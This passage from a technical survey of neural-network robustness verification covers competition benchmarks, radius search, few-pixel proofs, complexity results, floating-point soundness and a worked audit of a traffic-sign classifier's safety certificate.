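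The competition also shows how much faster verification has become since Reluplex. One of its benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. The original Reluplex runs took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a third tool, PyRAT, each settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

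The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five of the image benchmarks.

| Images and networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
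| Traffic signs, three binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG16 was the largest image classifier in the competition. Its 18 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to L∞ changes to all 150,528 input values, with a combined time limit of six hours. The proofs cover every image in the stated neighbourhoods, and the Oxford tools never produced such a proof for this network. But the number of proofs does not measure the size of those neighbourhoods, so it cannot be used to estimate VGG16's maximum safe radius.

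The difficulty of a problem depends on more than the network's size. α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems undecided on transformers about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, even though the L∞ distance was only 1/255. Their attention layers are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU units are. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images that a basic CROWN-style method could verify easily, so a random sample would have given a higher success rate. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. However, this benchmark can hardly expose a false proof, because the designers had also removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples.

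Verification can be slow even for networks trained to make it easier. One benchmark draws on six such networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Its designer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 2,994 of them (5%). The worst network had a timeout rate of 14%.

### Finding a radius by repeated verification

A verifier checks whether one neighbourhood contains an adversarial example, so finding a radius takes several calls. The standard method is a binary search. A proof at distance r raises the lower bound to r, and an adversarial example lowers the upper bound to r or less.

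Suppose the maximum safe radius lies between 0 and 0.064. The first call to the verifier tests 0.032 and proves safety. The second tests 0.048 and finds an adversarial example, so the third tests 0.040. Six calls that finish narrow the range to a width of 0.001. A timeout improves neither bound, so the final range may stay wide.

Verifiers normally start each call from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues instead save *conflicts*, combinations of on and off units that the verifier has ruled out. If no image within 0.048 of the original can have unit 3 on, unit 8 off and a different class, then no image within 0.040 can either. The third call, at 0.040, can therefore reuse conflicts from the second, at 0.048, but not from the first, at 0.032, which didn't cover images between 0.032 and 0.040 away. A solver for logical formulas checks each new case against the saved conflicts and can sometimes deduce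 that another unit must be on or off.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to the verifier Marabou and tried to find the radius for 1,000 MNIST digits to within 0.001. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of solved digits from 160 to 185. More than 80% of the digits remained unsolved, though the network was tiny compared with VGG16. Narrowing a radius to a small range can be much harder than proving safety at one modest distance, because the verifier must check distances close to the true radius, where the margin is very small.

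Some networks allow a more direct calculation. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power instead of applying ReLU. The boundary between two classes is then the solution set of a polynomial equation, and the L2 radius is the distance from the image to the nearest point on it. At that point x, the line from the image ξ meets the boundary at a right angle, which gives the conditions

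x − ξ + λ∇(f_c′ − f_c)(x) = 0 and f_c′(x) = f_c(x)

where f_c and f_c′ are the scores of the current class and a rival, and λ is an extra unknown. The method starts from a simpler system with known solutions, changes it gradually into this one while tracking the solutions, and keeps the nearest real solution. It returns the radius itself, without a binary search. But the standard upper limit on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes the approach impractical for full-size images.

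### Proofs for a few changed pixels

An MNIST digit has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels, and under L0 each chosen pixel can take any value. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026) presented a verifier that avoids testing the sets one by one. It first uses bound propagation to get a linear lower bound on the lead. Each pixel can lower this bound by only a limited amount, so subtracting the five largest amounts gives a bound that holds for every set.

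If the result is not positive, FocusBranch divides the sets into smaller groups and computes a tighter bound for each. One way is to fix a changed pixel and consider every choice for the others. Another is to use a *covering design*, a collection of larger sets that together contain every smaller one. For example, {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8} contain all six pairs from {1,3,7,8}, so the verifier checks three cases instead of six. FocusBranch tests a sample of cases to predict which strategy will be fastest. If it reaches a single set of five pixels that it still can't settle, it uses mixed-integer programming.

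Deng and colleagues ran an attack on most of the networks and excluded images where it found an adversarial example within the pixel limit. With a limit of five pixels, this left 740 cases across 11 networks. FocusBranch proved 641 of them, while the best earlier tool, COVERD+top-t-GP, proved 375. Each case had a 30-minute time limit on a server with a 48-core processor and four H100 graphics cards. The table shows how many of the remaining cases FocusBranch proved for five networks, and the average time per successful proof.

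| Network (neurons) | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (512) | 90 of 90, 0.3 s | 70 of 72, 10 s | 52 of 57, 18 s | 29 of 46, 54 s |
| MNIST, convolutional (3,604) | 84 of 84, 9 s | 74 of 74, 20 s | 67 of 67, 49 s | 55 of 62, 131 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional (4,504) | 68 of 68, 17 s | 54 of 60, 135 s | 32 of 54, 305 s | 4 of 47, 602 s |
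| CIFAR-10, convolutional (4,852) | 4 of 5, 302 s | – | – | – |
| MNIST, convolutional (34,688) | 8 of 9, 793 s | – | – | – |

For the first network, the attack found adversarial examples that changed at most five pixels for 43 of the 100 images. For 52 others, FocusBranch proved that any adversarial example must change at least six pixels. Five images remained undecided. In 2018, L0-TRE had tested changes to at most two pixels at a time on full-size digits, and had tried only a few values per pixel.

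The method still reaches its limits quickly. On the Fashion-MNIST network, the share of proved cases fell from 100% at three pixels to 9% at six. Deng and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network and the largest MNIST network only at three pixels. The bounds there were already so loose that FocusBranch relied heavily on mixed-integer programming.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

*Reachability* is the problem of deciding whether some input in a permitted region leads to an output in a stated set, such as a wrong class. Sälzer and Lange prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks made of linear pieces, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every such network.

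Their proof turns 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each input x stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ at 0 and 1 and is smaller in between, so the network can use it to test whether an input is exactly 0 or 1. For a clause without "not", 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if none is. The network can therefore reach a particular output only if the formula has a solution.

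Sälzer and Lange found flaws in two earlier proofs, one by Katz and colleagues and one by Ruan and colleagues. For example, the part of Katz and colleagues' network meant to accept only values near 0 or 1 also accepted 0.5.

The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases each take one of three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. The difficulty comes from the many combinations of ReLU units being on or off. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, one can try every combination in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. These results concern the worst case, so robustness may still be quick to prove for many real images.

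NP-completeness does not determine how fast the running time must grow. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption, 3SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer construction turns a 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLU units. If the hypothesis is true, the hardest verification problems therefore take time exponential in the number of units.

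In October 2026, OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Lance Fortnow reported on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lower bounds that relied on it are therefore no longer supported. According to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm solves 3SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) time. For 1,000 variables this is about 10¹⁶⁵ steps, ignoring constants, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying every combination. The algorithm does not directly speed up verification, because Sälzer and Lange's construction turns logic puzzles into networks, not the reverse. Verification also remains NP-complete, and whether P equals NP is still open.

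### Matching the method to the need

An attack is a good first step for someone who has the weights of an ordinary classifier and wants to know whether it is robust at a stated distance. Attacks are usually quick, and one adversarial example within that distance shows that the classifier is not robust there. If the attack finds nothing, α,β-CROWN or a similar verifier is the natural next step, with a binary search over distances if the goal is a radius. Mixed-integer programming is an option for small networks, and FocusBranch for changes to a few pixels.

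In 2018, DeepGO could handle layers that are not piecewise linear, such as sigmoid and softmax, which Reluplex could not. That advantage is now much smaller, because α,β-CROWN has bounding rules for sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and trigonometric functions, and supports recurrent networks and transformers. A method that only runs the network is still useful when the program contains an operation the verifier has no rule for, such as an unusual preprocessing step.

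None of these verifiers can run when the weights are secret, but a black-box search like SafeCV's can still give upper bounds. The 2026 competition included a black-box tool, SobolBox, which spreads test points over the permitted region and then searches around the most extreme outputs. It settled all 92 problems in two benchmarks with two and four inputs, but only 203 of 1,080 in one with 30 inputs. Its developer describes its "safe" answers as high-confidence but unsound, since it may miss a violation between the points it tests.

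DeepGO and its successor DeepAgn also work best when few inputs vary, and they give a proof only with a valid Lipschitz constant. Without one, a black-box tester can still try every one-pixel change to a stored greyscale digit and establish whether any of them alters the classification.

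## Judging a reported safe radius

People usually report a robustness result as one line, such as "safe within 0.08". This may mean that a tool proved a property of every image in a neighbourhood, or only that an attack ran for ten minutes without finding an adversarial example. To tell which, a reader needs the network, the image, the tool's log and the exact property that the tool checked.

### Which image, distance and classes

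Running the network on the stored image should reproduce the class and confidences in the log. If it doesn't, the certificate applies to another image, another version of the network or different preprocessing. If the network misclassifies the original image, the certificate only shows that it gives the same wrong class to every image within the certified radius.

A radius is also meaningful only if the scale of the pixel values is known. An L∞ radius of 2 is tiny if pixel values run from 0 to 255, and larger than any possible change if they run from 0 to 1. Many programs divide the values by their standard deviation before the network receives them. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.08 at the network's input is 0.02 on the original scale.

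A reader can sometimes spot a problem with the scale from the reported distances alone. Huang and colleagues give the distance for DLV's altered stop sign as 0.045 in L1 and 0.19 in L2. The L1 distance between two images is never smaller than the L2 distance, so at least one of these figures must be on another scale, perhaps an average per pixel. They can't be reliably compared with another tool's radius until their scales are known.

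The property file shows which classes a result covers. Ladner and colleagues explain that the files in the VNN-COMP competition describe a counterexample, so "unsat" (no counterexample exists) is the safe verdict. For a ten-class network, a non-targeted property lists nine alternatives, one for each class other than the original. If the file lists only one alternative, "unsat" establishes only targeted safety, meaning that this one class cannot overtake the original.

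### Proved bound or unsuccessful attack

If the log lists random restarts and a success rate, the radius is probably the distance at which an attack stopped finding adversarial examples, not a proved lower bound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks on which attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. They picked altered inputs at random within the permitted distance and trained each network both to misclassify them and to resist attacks. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack still succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and in every one of these cases it would be wrong to take the failed attack as proof of safety. Because these networks were trained to hide counterexamples, they don't show how often attacks miss them in ordinary networks.

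It is still worth attacking a network that comes with a proof, since one misclassified image inside the radius refutes the certificate.

### Varied inputs and unchecked assumptions

The property file also gives a lower and an upper limit for each input value. If the two limits are equal, the tool kept that input fixed. DLV varied only selected dimensions of a hidden layer, and DeepGO varied only eight pixels. An attack that changes inputs the tool kept fixed may find an adversarial example well inside the stated radius.

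If the proof uses a Lipschitz constant, the reader should check whether the constant was computed from the network's weights or estimated from sampled slopes, which can miss a steep part of the function. Comparing the network's outputs on many pairs of images can show that the constant is too small, if any pair's outputs differ by more than it allows, but cannot prove that it is large enough.

A constant computed from the weights can also be too small. In L2, it depends on the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which programs approximate step by step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that power iteration, a common method, approaches this value from below, while Gram iteration approaches it from above. A program that stops power iteration early therefore uses a constant that is too small to be safe.

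For a proof on a grid, the log should show that the Lipschitz condition held at every grid image. If the program tested far fewer images than the neighbourhood contains, it did not check the condition for the whole grid.

### Changes outside the ball

A proof about one photograph of a stop sign does not cover another photograph of the same sign. To describe a whole network, Murray reports the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust at a fixed radius. This share, like an average radius, is only an estimate for images outside the test set.

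Small changes of viewpoint usually fall outside the ball too. For example, a white, block-shaped 7 on a black 28 × 28 image might have a stem 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, and a top stroke 2 pixels thick that extends 8 pixels to the left of the stem. Erasing the stroke leaves a 1.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the 7 one pixel to the right | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Erase the top stroke | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
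| Brighten the black background by 0.1 | 728 | 72.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

Under all four distances, the 1 is at least as close to the original as the moved 7 is. Any ball around the original that contains the moved 7 therefore also contains the 1, so a network that kept its answer throughout that ball would make a mistake. The image with the brighter background is inside an L∞ ball of radius 0.1, but an L2 certificate would need a radius of 2.7 to cover it.

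*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same objection: people barely notice a slight rotation or shift, even when it is large by these distances, and images a small distance apart can look different to them. The distances also weight all pixels equally, although pixels that form edges matter more.

Experiments with people support the objection. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which none of these distances fitted human perception, and neither did earth mover's distance, the structural similarity index or distances between a deep network's internal representations. The researchers also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also used people's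 ratings and found the norms unsuitable, but it recommends replacing them with image-quality metrics. Structural similarity is one such metric, so the two studies seem to disagree about what would work better.

### Substituting another distance or manipulation

The Oxford approach does not depend on any particular distance measure, which is the best defence against this objection. In DLV, for example, the user can choose the norm, the region and the manipulations.

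For example, suppose that rotating an image changes the correct class's lead by at most 0.2 per degree, and a program tests every second degree from −10° to 10°. If the lead is above 0.2 at all 11 angles, it stays positive at every angle in between, because each is within one degree of a tested angle. This proof covers images far outside any small ball, but it needs a valid limit on the change per degree, and it covers only rotations made by that particular program, without added noise. Fog and rain are harder because someone first has to choose a formula for them, and the proof then covers only the images that the formula can produce.

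Any such choice rests, as in DLV, on the assumption that a person would give every image in the region the same label. The proof does not check this assumption, but one can look for failures by viewing images from the edge of the region to see whether they still show the same object.

The defence also does not extend the published safety results to rain or a new camera angle, because Huang and colleagues changed hidden activations by fixed steps in their image experiments.

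### Real-number proofs and deployed networks

Most proofs treat a network as a calculation with real numbers. But a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 1, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. The same happens in single precision at 2²⁴.

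A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it correctly bounds the network's outputs in real-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues call it *practically sound* only if its bounds also include every output the deployed network can produce. The order of additions in a deployed network depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once.

To show that the difference matters, they hid switches in an MNIST network. Each switch is a neuron that adds up constants whose total depends on the precision or order of the additions. The hardest to detect, Order3, adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then subtracts ω. From left to right, the total is 512. If ω comes first or second, rounding removes all the ones and the total is 0, which makes the network misclassify. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the switches off and 0.11% with one on.

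Szász and colleagues ran the three order-based networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a processor or a graphics card, and batches of one or ten images. They also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images.

| Switch | Environments that turned it on | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
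| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 0 of 10 |

With the PyTorch library on a graphics card, the Order1 network failed when it processed images one at a time and worked when it processed ten together. Every verifier detected the Order1 switch, but none detected the precision switch, which also worked in practice. The Order3 result is more theoretical because its switch did not turn on in any of the eight environments.

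An attacker made these networks, so Murray's measurements are a better guide to the risk in ordinary ones. Murray tested a certifier that does its own calculations exactly, so only the network's rounding could make a certificate false. For three untampered networks, Murray found false certificates only at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search of 8-bit images found none.

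Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same, but the rounding errors become about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and for 24 of them Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently.

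*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs. The risk depends on how much of the predicted class's lead remains at the edge of the ball. A certifier based on Lipschitz constants usually underestimates the radius, so enough lead remains to absorb small rounding errors. An exact verifier that searches for the largest provable radius leaves almost no lead to absorb them.

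Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball and requiring a lead large enough to cover this as well. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It assumes that the device rounds each operation to the nearest value, as the usual standard specifies.

Szász and colleagues think that bound propagation can be sound in practice if the device always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the device. A network file in the common ONNX format does not contain enough detail for the verifier to do this. A certificate for deployed software should therefore name the device, library, precision and batch size. Large differences between the outputs on that device and those in the log are a warning sign.

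### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

A verifier can also have a bug. VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

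Zhou and colleagues describe such a case from 2023. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark, and no other participant could find a counterexample, but a problem with an external solver had made the proofs unsound. The proofs that ACT reported for this benchmark in 2026 therefore need independent checking.

Counterexamples can be wrong too. Earlier competitions accepted some whose altered input fell outside the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the altered input to lie within the limits, with no tolerance.

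Hidden counterexamples make false proofs easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues used those in *SoundnessBench* to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark for the competition. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight on it. A penalty can mean a wrong verdict or the lack of a valid counterexample.

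*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach. Its tool, VeriStress-GT, generates problems that are safe by construction. One type uses pairs of ReLU units with inputs 0.1 + t and 0.1 − t, where t depends on the change to the image. The two inputs add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. The correct class's score is the smallest of these larger values across all pairs, and every other class scores 0, so the class cannot change. But if t ranges from −1 to 1, either unit can be off. A verifier that bounds the units separately has to allow for both being off at once, which would make the score 0.

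For another type of problem, Troxell and colleagues computed a small network's exact radius by mixed-integer programming and tested whether verifiers could prove safety at a slightly smaller radius. They ran five verifiers on 225 problems of various types, with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Verifier | Proved safe | Wrongly reported unsafe | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
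| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight wrong answers are false alarms, many of them due to numerical tolerances. False proofs are more dangerous to someone relying on a certificate. Troxell and colleagues found a bug that caused false proofs when they set the radius above the exact value. One verifier, which they do not name, checked the possible wrong classes one after another but kept only the last result. If an image could be misclassified as an earlier class but not as the last one, the verifier reported the network safe. The developers have since fixed the bug. Listing the classes in a different order can reveal similar errors, because the order should not change the verdict.

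Some of the "known" answers are less certain than the paper suggests. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched for a class boundary from 50 random starting points and assumed safety if they found none, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove safety. Another 31 answers depend on the numerical accuracy of the mixed-integer solver.

In the long term, the VNN-COMP organisers want verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check. Until then, running a second verifier with a different design is a useful precaution.

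### Auditing an invented certificate

Suppose a supplier delivers a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes and the certificate "Image 17, stop sign: safe within 0.08". The log contains these details:

- The image has 32 × 32 colour pixels, or 3,072 values. The program scales them to between 0 and 1 and then divides them by 0.25.
- The radius is an L2 distance at the network's input.
- The network's confidence is 0.84 for "stop" and 0.12 for the runner-up.
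- The Lipschitz constants, computed from the weights by Gram iteration, are 5 for "stop" and at most 4 for any other class.
- The closest adversarial example from an attack is a stored image at an L2 distance of 0.31, on the 0-to-1 scale.

The auditor reruns the network and gets the same confidences. The top class's lead is 0.72 and can shrink by at most 9 per unit of distance, so the class cannot change at any distance below 0.72/9 = 0.08. This is a proved lower bound on the maximum safe radius in real arithmetic, and it covers all 42 other classes and changes to all 3,072 values.

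On the 0-to-1 scale, the radius is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. This radius does not allow for rounding error, because the guaranteed lead falls to zero at the edge of the ball. Suppose an analysis like Murray's shows that rounding on the intended device, including during preprocessing, changes the lead by at most 0.0009 anywhere in the ball. The real-number lead at the original image is then at least 0.7191, and the device's lead at distance r is at least 0.7191 − 9r − 0.0009. This is positive for r below 0.0798, or about 0.0199 on the 0-to-1 scale.

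A distance of 0.0199 allows a change of five grey levels in one value, or of one level in each of 25 values. Brightening the whole picture by one level, which nobody would notice, changes it by a distance of √3072/255, or about 0.217. This is almost eleven times the proved radius, so the certificate does not cover that change.

Finally, the auditor runs the network on the stored adversarial example, confirms that the network does not classify it as "stop", and measures its distance from image 17 again. The auditor can then write: "On the named device and software, this network classifies every 8-bit image within an L2 distance of 0.0199 of image 17 as 'stop', with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the nearest image it classifies differently is at most 0.31 away."
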